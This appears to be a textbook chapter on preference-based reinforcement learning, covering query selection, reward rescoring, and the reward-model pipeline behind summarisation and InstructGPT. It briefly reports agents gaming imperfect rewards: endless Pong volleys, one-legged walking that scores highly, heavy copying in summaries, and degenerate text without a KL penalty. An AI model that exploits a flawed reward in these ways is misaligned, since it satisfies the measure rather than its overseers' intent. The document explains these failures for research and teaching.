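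Picking pairs at random worked better on some tasks than picking them by disagreement within the ensemble. Disagreement is only a rough guide to how useful an answer will be for training, and later tests of selection by disagreement have also had mixed results.

Agents did badly when all the labels were collected at the start of training. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour moved away from what the early clips had shown. On Atari, this version had 5,000 labels instead of 5,500, but that difference is probably too small to explain the result. Of all the ablations, this one gives the clearest reason to keep collecting labels during training.

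**Absolute scores.** In another version, the reward model learned to predict each clip's true total reward instead of the winner of a pair. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, where rewards vary greatly in size and are hard to predict exactly. On Atari, where the experiment reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither version was consistently better. The main reason for choosing comparisons was that people give them more consistently than scores, but this experiment didn't test that because its scores contained no errors.

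### How long a clip should be

In another ablation, run only on the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the clips with single frames. The agents did much worse, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. In general, they found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame.

The practical value of a comparison depends on how much information it provides per second of the person's time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Shortening clips below one or two seconds barely reduced this time, because people need a moment to understand what they are seeing. Above that length, the time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, so Christiano and colleagues chose about the shortest clips in that range. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who had earlier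 asked about whole trajectories, and used less than ten times as much human time.

In later experiments, too, single steps were too short. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) varied clip length from 1 to 20 steps, using synthetic preferences, and found that longer clips generally helped, though the effect ranged from large to none. Clips can also be too long, at least for some algorithms. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train a policy from clips without a reward model, and found that clips of intermediate length worked best. They assume that a person judges a clip by the reward in it plus a guess at how well things will go afterwards. Errors in that guess matter more when the clip is short. But their algorithm also multiplies one probability ratio per step, and over a long clip the product can become huge or tiny. A method that fits a reward model has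 no such product, so its best clip length may be greater.

Clips of one or two seconds remain common, and they create a problem in tasks with several stages. One clip may show a robot reaching for a door handle while the other shows it pulling the door open. The person then has to compare different parts of the job, and her preference may give little information about how well the robot did either. *STAIR* (2025) aims to match clips by stage. Its authors acted as the labellers, and in one experiment judged whether pairs of two-second clips came from the same stage.

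### Rescoring old experience when the reward changes

On-policy methods handle a changing reward by discarding their experience, which wastes data. An off-policy method needs much less practice because it keeps past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. However, each stored step keeps the reward it received at the time. Suppose the tea arm once swung the cup quickly and the reward model gave that step 0.6. The person dislikes fast swings, and after training on more of their answers, the model would give the same step −0.3. If the buffer still holds the 0.6, the agent will keep learning that fast swings are good.

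Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved this by rescoring every stored step whenever the reward model changes. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent explores without any human answers.
2. A person compares pairs of clips, and the program updates an ensemble of three reward models.
3. The updated model rescores the whole replay buffer.
4. The agent practises with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, and adds new steps to the buffer.
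5. At fixed intervals, the program returns to the second step.

On the walking tasks the interval was 20,000 steps, so without rescoring, a buffer of 100,000 steps would mix scores from five reward models. Rescoring requires no further answers or simulator time.

The exploration phase makes the first questions more useful. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and there is little to say about two clips of twitching. PEBBLE instead starts by rewarding the robot for reaching unfamiliar states:

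$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest to $s_t$ among the states visited so far, so the reward is high when the robot's state is far from those it has already visited. These early steps stay in the buffer, and the agent can also learn from them once there is a reward model.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running robots, with a program supplying the answers and ten runs per setting. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE performed as well as the same algorithm did with the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method performed worse than its own algorithm did with the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. The team also removed parts of PEBBLE on the four-legged robot and found that rescoring made a large difference and that exploration improved the result further.

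Manipulation needed far more answers. The limits for six tasks with a simulated robot arm ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. At four seconds each, 50,000 would take a person about 55 hours. The experiments with real people were much smaller. The team taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, though the two experiments used different benchmark suites and both teams judged the flips by eye. The team also used 200 answers to train a robot to walk on both legs. The benchmark's own reward had produced a robot that got top scores while walking on one leg.

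In these comparisons, PEBBLE differed from the older method in several ways at once. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave both methods the same exploration phase and the same way of choosing queries. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, especially manipulation tasks, so much of its advantage probably comes from reusing experience. They also compared spreading queries evenly over training with asking more at the beginning or at the end. With the total number of queries fixed, the schedule made little difference on most tasks. This doesn't contradict the Pong result, because queries continued under all three schedules as the policy changed.

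Both methods often did badly when 10% of the answers were wrong. The versions tested used the plain Bradley–Terry formula, without the 2017 allowance for random answers, which itself implies an error rate of only 5%. The error rate among real people may be higher than 10%. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites research in which human labellers disagreed with each other about 25% of the time.

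Rescoring is still in use. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model compares clips of traffic in place of a person, and the program rescores every stored step after each update of the reward model. The method of Assmus and colleagues avoids the problem because it has no reward model. However, it needs several evaluators to judge each pair, because it estimates the size of the preference from how they split. If seven out of ten prefer the left clip, for example, the estimate is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$.

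### Asking people less

The estimate that labels cost about as much as computing dates from 2017, and research on control tasks has continued to look for ways to use fewer labels. One approach is to have a pretrained model label the easier pairs of clips. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and passed only the uncertain pairs to people. On simulated manipulation tasks, this did at least as well as existing methods with as few as half the human labels.

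Large models of this kind are slow, however. When Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge, it took about five seconds per query, as long as the contractors of 2017. They therefore gave most of the work to a small embedding model, which measures how closely each video frame matches a phrase such as "open the door" and answers in under a hundredth of a second. The clip with the higher total match wins. The program then checks this label against the current reward model:

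- If the reward model gives the label a high enough probability, the program keeps it.
- If the probability is below one in a thousand, the program assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
- In between, the program can ask an "oracle", a more reliable judge, as far as the budget allows. The oracle's answers also help to retrain the embedding model.

Across eight manipulation tasks, with five runs each, this took about half as many oracle answers as PEBBLE on most tasks and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When the embedding model had already adapted to a related task, the number fell from 25,000 to 2,500 in the best case. But Ghosh and colleagues don't describe any human labellers, so it isn't clear how much of this reduction would remain with less consistent answers.

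*DAPPER* (2025) reports that vision-language models are often overconfident when choosing between clips of a robot, which is a problem if the program relies on their confidence to decide when to ask a person. Legged robots have to keep up speed, stay stable and move smoothly at once, and *MAPL* (2026) uses a separate pretrained scoring model for each.

Other researchers get more out of the human feedback they collect. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs with clearly different movements, which are easier for people to compare. It tests this on six simulated and four real manipulation tasks. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's interventions on a real robot as preferences, so the program can learn from moments when the person would have stepped in anyway.

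A designer can also start from an imperfect hand-written reward and use comparisons only to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) finds that this takes fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. After two corrections, the repaired reward already led to much better behaviour than every alternative tested, except in a traffic task, where it tied with one.

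*Residual Reward Models* (2025) also builds on prior knowledge. Its study with five volunteers gives a reason for some caution about results from synthetic labels, which a program assigns by choosing the clip with the higher return. The volunteers saw each clip's true return as a guide for close cases, but in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

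## Choosing which comparison to ask a robot's user

A person teaching a robot at home may be willing to answer fifteen questions, whereas contractors answered thousands for each Atari game. With so few answers, the choice of which pairs of trajectories to show her matters a great deal. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) keep the number of questions small in two ways. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features the designer has chosen, so there are only a few weights to learn. Their program also calculates how much the answer about each candidate pair should narrow down those weights.

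Like the Atari method, this one learns a reward in repeated rounds from choices between two clips. Selecting Atari clips by disagreement sometimes did worse than picking them at random, but the reward here is a handful of weights instead of a neural network, so the method can calculate much more exactly which comparison to ask.

### Updating the weights after an answer

The reward of a trajectory is

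$$R(\tau) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\tau),$$

where $\Phi(\tau)$ lists the trajectory's features and $\omega$ holds one weight for each. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, tested this form in a driving simulator. The features were the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance from another car, so the program had four weights to learn.

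Like the program of Wilson and colleagues, this one updates a probability distribution after every answer, but the distribution covers reward weights instead of policy weights. The literature calls it a belief and writes $b(\omega)$. When the person answers query $Q$ with choice $q$, the new belief is

$$b_{i+1}(\omega) \propto P(q \mid Q, \omega)\, b_i(\omega)$$

The probability $P(q \mid Q, \omega)$ usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the tea arm's deliveries have two features, speed and steadiness, and the program assumes the person cares about only one of them. The left delivery scores 3 for speed and 1 for steadiness, and the right delivery scores 1 for speed and 3 for steadiness. Someone who cares only about speed would choose the left delivery with probability 0.88, and someone who cares only about steadiness would choose it with probability 0.12. If the program starts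 with both possibilities equally likely and the person chooses the right delivery, the probability that they care about steadiness rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

The features replace the distance function in the earlier method. But once the program has learned the weights, the robot still has to find a good trajectory for them.

### How much an answer can reveal

Now suppose that four hypotheses about the weights, A to D, are equally likely. Identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information, or two yes-or-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining options. If A and B predict that the person will choose the left clip, and C and D predict the right one, either answer leaves two hypotheses and yields 1 bit. If A, B and C all predict the left clip and only D predicts the right one, the answer will be "right" a quarter of the time and settle the matter. But three quarters of the time it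 will be "left", and three hypotheses will remain. The average yield is

$$2 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 1\right) = 0.81 \text{ bits.}$$

Real people don't answer so reliably, and researchers have scored questions in several ways to allow for this.

**Volume removal**, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced, multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the person's answer under that hypothesis, without rescaling the results to add up to 1. The total therefore shrinks, and the program picks the pair with the largest expected shrinkage. If $p$ is the average predicted chance that the person will choose the left clip, the expected shrinkage is $2p(1-p)$.

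**Entropy of the predicted answer** measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of which clip the person will choose. It also depends only on $p$ and peaks at $p = 0.5$, so for choices between two clips, it ranks questions in the same order as volume removal.

**Disagreement** is the variance of the hypotheses' predictions, as in the ensemble that Christiano and colleagues used.

**Information gain** is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Bıyık and colleagues rewrite it as a difference between two entropies:

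$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q, b) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim b}\left[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, because the person finds the choice hard.

| Chance of "left" under A, B, C, D | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Volume removed | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
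|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of one half, perhaps because the two clips are identical. The entropy of the answer is therefore at its maximum. But an answer of "left" halves the probability of all four hypotheses, and rescaling returns each to one quarter, so the program has learned nothing even though half of the volume was removed. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of identical clips is always among the best possible choices under volume removal and always among the worst under information gain.

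Nearly identical pairs also make poor questions. Suppose a self-driving car has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, and any speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour is equally likely. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but no passenger can feel the difference. The information-gain rule avoids this question because the second entropy is nearly as large as the first.

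### Whether people find the questions easier

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain on simulated users and then on real ones. With simulated users, information gain learned the weights faster in all four environments, averaged over 100 runs, whether or not users could answer "about equal". That option helped volume removal considerably, because a pair of identical clips was no longer an ideal question.

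Fifteen people then answered questions about the driving simulator and about a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 30 pairs per task in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced them. They found the information-gain pairs easier to judge in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). In the two simulated tasks, significantly fewer of the information-gain pairs were ones they said they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those two tasks, they watched the best trajectory according to each learned reward, and on average preferred the one for the reward learned with information gain ($p < 0.05$).

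Participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to encourage consistent answers. This probably made their answers fit a weighted sum better, though it applied equally to both rules.

An easy question doesn't always reassure the user. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research by Habibian and colleagues, who found that information-gain questions can give people the wrong impression of what the robot has learned. A user who sees two clips that differ clearly in steadiness may think the arm still hasn't learned to carry a cup, even if only one detail is uncertain.

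### Starting from a demonstration

A choice between two clips carries at most 1 bit, so 15 answers carry at most 15. A demonstration can convey much more at once, but people don't always demonstrate what they want, even with a machine they can steer well. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people want a self-driving car to be more timid than they are behind the wheel themselves. Their method, DemPref, therefore uses demonstrations only to form the initial belief:

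$$b_0(\omega) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta_D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{\tau \in D} \Phi(\tau)\right) P(\omega)$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $P(\omega)$ is the belief before any demonstrations, and $\beta_D$ sets how strongly they affect the belief. Comparisons then refine the belief.

In simulation, starting with one demonstration reduced the number of questions needed. After a demonstration and 10 comparisons, the program had learned the weights as well as it did after 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with the robot arm. Adding more demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the lander, better only early on for the car, and worse for the arm. Good demonstrations are much harder to give for the arm, and several poor ones led the program to assign higher probability to the wrong weights.

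A study with 15 people and a real robot arm compared DemPref with inverse reinforcement learning. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They gave the demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. They judged that the arm did the task better after DemPref, and more of them would choose DemPref for a similar job (both $p < 0.05$). After training on demonstrations alone, the arm often didn't try to reach the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block.

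However, participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use ($p = 0.297$). The program took about 45 seconds to produce each query, or about 11 minutes over 15 queries, and several participants complained about the wait. This study also used volume removal, and one participant found it tricky to work out what they were being asked in each comparison.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a proof that asking for demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking for them last. They reason that a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, while the program can choose better questions if it has already seen one. This is sound for a single question. For a series, the proof also requires that the questions the program chooses one at a time form the better series, which choosing the best next question doesn't ensure. In their simulations, asking for demonstrations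 first was consistently better, but by small margins.

### Bits that don't change the behaviour

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights alike, even though some of it doesn't affect what the robot will do. Suppose hypotheses A and B both make the arm carry the tea slowly round the edge of the table, and C and D both make it go straight across. A question that separates A and B from C and D yields 1 bit and settles which route to take. A question that separates A and C from B and D also yields 1 bit, but leaves the route as uncertain as before.

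*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* describes this problem and an earlier remedy by Wilde and colleagues. Their program looks for two plausible sets of weights where mistaking one for the other would make the robot choose a much worse trajectory, then asks the person to compare the best trajectory for each. This finds good trajectories faster than information gain does, but the program must be able to compute the best trajectory for any weights it considers.

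The generalised method lets the designer supply a function $f$ that measures how closely two rewards agree in the ways that matter, such as how they rank a set of trajectories. The program then picks the question that should, on average, make two rewards drawn from the updated belief agree most. Information gain about the weights is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the belief. The designer can also define $f$ on trajectories from the place where the robot will work, even if people answer questions about a simulator. In experiments that moved rewards to a new setting, the method did up to 85% better than information gain.

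### Selecting clips for a neural reward model

A neural reward model has thousands of weights or more, so programs usually fall back on the disagreement of a small ensemble or the entropy of a single network's prediction. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested several selection rules on a simulated four-legged robot, using PEBBLE with ten runs per setting. Disagreement and entropy both did better than random selection. Choosing clips to cover as many different situations as possible did no better than random and took longer.

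Entropy did well despite the coin-toss problem. A single network can predict 50% either because the clips are equally good or because it hasn't learned enough to tell them apart, and in the second case the answer is useful. The results suggest that the second case came up often enough to make up for the wasted questions. When the simulated teacher could answer "equal", it did so more often under disagreement and entropy than under the other rules, but the robot still learned to walk better under those two.

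B-Pref's main purpose is to test methods on teachers who don't answer perfectly. It has six simulated teachers:

- one that always picks the clip with the higher true reward
- one that chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model
- one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time
- one that skips a pair when neither clip is good enough
- one that answers "equal" when the rewards are close
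- a short-sighted one, which gives more weight to the end of each clip

On the four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped pairs or answered "equal" were more useful than the one with perfect answers. The Bradley–Terry teacher and the one that made mistakes often led to poor results. Lee and colleagues also tried softening the labels, so that the chosen clip counted as 95% preferred instead of 100%. This resembles the allowance for random answers in the 2017 method, but it helped only slightly with the 10% error rate. The finding that the schedule of questions makes little difference comes only from tests with the perfect teacher, so asking more questions early or late might still matter for a teacher who makes mistakes.

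### Questions about behaviour the robot has left behind

A question can be informative about the reward as a whole without helping the robot at its current stage. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that clips selected from an agent's whole history often show behaviour that the current policy would rarely produce. For example, the tea arm may now carry the cup steadily but stop short of the table. Its reward model may be most uncertain about wild swings from the first day, but the person's answer about those won't teach the arm to reach further.

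The 2017 method mostly avoided this problem because it took clips from the agent's latest trajectories. The problem returned with PEBBLE, which keeps old experience and selects clips from it. It is probably less serious for a linear reward with few weights, since an answer about any trajectory helps to estimate weights that apply everywhere. A neural network, by contrast, learns mainly about behaviour similar to the clips.

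As a simple remedy, Hu and colleagues picked pairs of clips at random from a smaller store, which in most tasks held the latest 10 trajectories instead of 100. Their full method, QPA, also draws half of the experience the agent practises on from recent trajectories, and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs that inherit its label.

| Task and number of answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
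|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Half-Cheetah running, 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Four-legged running, 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid standing, 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |
| Opening a drawer, 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% ± 17 |

The table gives total reward for the walking and running tasks and success rate for the drawer task, with the standard deviation after each figure. Each task had only five runs, and a program answered the comparison questions. The gain in two-legged walking is large, but in the last three rows the spread between runs is wider than the difference between the methods.

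QPA changes three things at once, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of questions. Hu and colleagues therefore added only the new selection rule to PEBBLE in three of the two-legged tasks, and results still improved considerably. Drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from older experience made results worse. However, a very small store can produce pairs that look too much alike. In a small test with real people, two of whom gave 100 answers about the Half-Cheetah, QPA again learned more than PEBBLE from the same number of answers.

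### Asking several questions at once

Choosing one question at a time makes the person wait while the program updates its belief and searches for the next pair. Asking questions in batches avoids most of the waiting and lets several people answer in parallel. But the program can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question, and if it fills a batch with the ten highest-scoring pairs, they may be ten versions of the same question. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) includes batch methods based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that make sets of similar items unlikely.

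Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take their approach from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements to make the resulting estimates as precise as possible. With a linear reward, each question amounts to a measurement along the difference between the two trajectories' features, $x = \Phi(\tau) - \Phi(\tau')$. The program adds these up in a design matrix:

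$$V = \lambda I + \sum_k x_k x_k^\top$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. The larger $V$ is in some direction, the more precisely the answers determine the weights in that direction. One common criterion is to maximize the determinant of $V$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the tea arm's user has already compared ten pairs that differ by one unit of speed and have the same steadiness. The determinant is then 11 × 1 = 11. Another such pair would raise it to 12, while a pair that differs only by one unit of steadiness would raise it to 22. Because $V$ depends only on the questions, the criterion can be used to choose a varied batch before anyone has answered.

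Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that their batch algorithm needs far fewer comparisons than their basic version to perform similarly, and that its results can be comparable to those from training on a given reward.

### What the guarantees cover

Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, so almost all of these methods are greedy: they choose the best next question without considering later ones. For volume removal, Sadigh and colleagues proved that the greedy choice comes within a fixed factor of the best possible series. But the guarantee concerns the volume removed, and random answers also remove volume. Information gain has no comparable guarantee. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* gives a near-optimality result when $f$ meets two conditions: further answers never reduce the expected agreement, and no question becomes more useful by being asked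 later.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The designer sets a minimum amount of information for each question, and the program stops when no remaining question is expected to exceed its minimum. Their proof relies on the fact that a fixed list of questions can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield alone. That limit may not hold when the program picks each question after seeing the last answer, because one answer can in principle reveal which question will be most useful next. The rule may therefore stop slightly too soon. The designer also has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

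The error bound in Hu and colleagues' paper applies to the policy's current behaviour. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step on average over that behaviour, and the agent's estimate of long-run value under the learned reward is off by at most $\alpha$, then its error about the true value is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the long run. The bound supports asking about recent behaviour, but it doesn't show that the policy will discover anything better.

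A stronger kind of guarantee covers the whole course of learning. In the basic algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, each round draws a random set of weights from around the current estimate, trains a policy for those weights, and asks the person to compare one of its trajectories with one from the previous policy. The random draw makes the program try policies that might turn out better than its best guess. Regret is the amount by which the two policies in each round fall short of the best one, averaged over the two and added up over $T$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most of the order of

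$$\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T \log^3(dT/\delta)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Apart from the logarithm, the bound on the average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The constant $\kappa$ reflects how one-sided the comparisons can become, since an answer that is almost certain says little about the size of the difference. It is 4 if the two rewards are always equal and about 150 if they can differ by 5.

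The guarantee holds if the true reward is linear in the given features, people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the training procedure reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any weights. Such procedures exist for some restricted classes of problem. For real robots, engineers generally use algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which often work well but aren't guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy.

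## Training a reward model first in summarisation and InstructGPT

The robot methods limit how many questions people have to answer. When researchers at the AI company OpenAI turned to language models in 2019, they instead paid for tens of thousands of answers, and their biggest problem was answer quality. Over the next three years they developed a staged pipeline that trains the language model against a frozen reward model.

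### From continuous labelling to batches

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first of these projects, didn't divide training into separate stages. It trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Hired labellers picked the best of four responses to each prompt, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more responses.

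In the online version, labellers judged the current policy's responses throughout training, and the program refitted the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, they judged only responses from the original model. For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough and the two versions did equally well. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, labellers preferred the online model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The size of the online model's advantage is uncertain, because training runs vary and repeating them with people is expensive. In the same evaluation, a model trained on 30,000 labels beat one trained on 60,000 on 60% of the Reddit posts.

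In the online summaries, 71% of the sentences for Reddit posts and 98% of those for news articles were copied whole from the source. Labellers still preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and nobody had told the labellers to penalise it, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some were simply checking for copied sentences because this is quick. When choosing the best of four responses, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labellers only about 40%, compared with 25% for random choices.

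With continuous labelling, the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeller's answers by the time a quality check identified that person. The engineering was also difficult, because a bug in the labelling, the reward fitting or the reinforcement learning broke the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues therefore planned to collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trained.

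Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Because they didn't need the comparisons immediately, they could train labellers, answer their questions in a chat room and give them regular feedback. Labellers also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs in a test set, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

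Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in successive batches. They trained new reward models as the dataset grew and sent summaries from new policies to the labellers along the way. In nearly a quarter of the comparisons used to train the final reward model, at least one summary came from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning.

### The stages in InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the pipeline from summaries to almost any written request. They started from GPT-3, which has up to 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

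1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them by supervised learning. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors rank them.
3. A reward model learns to predict the rankings. It starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number.
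4. The fine-tuned model writes new answers to about 31,000 prompts, the frozen reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Stiennon and colleagues showed people two summaries at a time. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers, which produces more comparisons per prompt. Ranking four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst gives six pairs: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs.

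These pairs aren't independent pieces of evidence, however. With nine answers, each one appears in eight pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one file, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

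Here $x$ is the prompt, $K$ is the number of answers, and $y_w$ is the higher-ranked answer in each pair. The reward model then scores each answer once instead of once per pair, which also saves computation. Comparisons don't determine a zero point, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers scored 0 on average.

### Why a whole answer counts as one action

InstructGPT's training ends each episode after one complete answer, which makes the task a bandit problem, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning. A designer could instead treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, because a language model writes one token at a time.

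This suits the data, because people judge complete answers and can say little about the first half of a sentence. It also loses little, because a language model's next state is simply the text so far plus the token it just wrote, whereas the tea arm has to observe where the cup ends up after each movement.

The training algorithm still has to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. Both projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in each update. A second network, the value function, estimates the final score from the unfinished text, which helps PPO to work out which tokens deserve credit. The two views fit together because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

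$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

### The penalty and the best policy under it

The policy doesn't maximise the reward model's score alone. It also pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in InstructGPT is the model after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

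The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the program subtracts $\beta$ times each answer's log ratio from that answer's score.

The penalty keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, and makes the policy less likely to give the same answer every time. It also keeps the output in ordinary language. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

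The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Let

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging for $r$ and substituting into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

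Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The values in the fourth column add to 3.78, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. B becomes the most likely answer, but A keeps more than a third of the probability because it was the most likely answer under the reference policy. Always giving B would earn a reward of 2 minus a penalty of $\ln(1/0.3) = 1.20$, for a total of 0.80. Leaving the policy unchanged would earn 1.10 with no penalty, and the best policy earns a total of 1.33. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities would hardly move (0.49, 0.33 and 0.18), and with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would give B almost every time.

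Real prompts have too many possible answers to compute $Z(x)$, so the pipeline approaches the optimum by reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close reinforcement learning came by using a sentiment classifier as a known reward and estimating the optimum from many samples. A significant gap remained after 2 million training continuations, but longer training largely closed it. Direct preference optimisation later used the same formula for the optimum to avoid training a separate reward model.

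InstructGPT's objective has one more term, which continues training on the kind of text GPT-3 first learned from. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The added training greatly reduced these declines and didn't lower contractors' ratings.

### What the human judges preferred

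Labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by this pipeline to the original posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate summaries, 43% of the time. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for summary length, labellers still preferred the summaries from the larger of the two preference-trained models, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. The researchers didn't test having labellers spend the same amount of time writing good summaries for the model to imitate, because that was too expensive, so the result doesn't show that comparisons are the better use of people's time.

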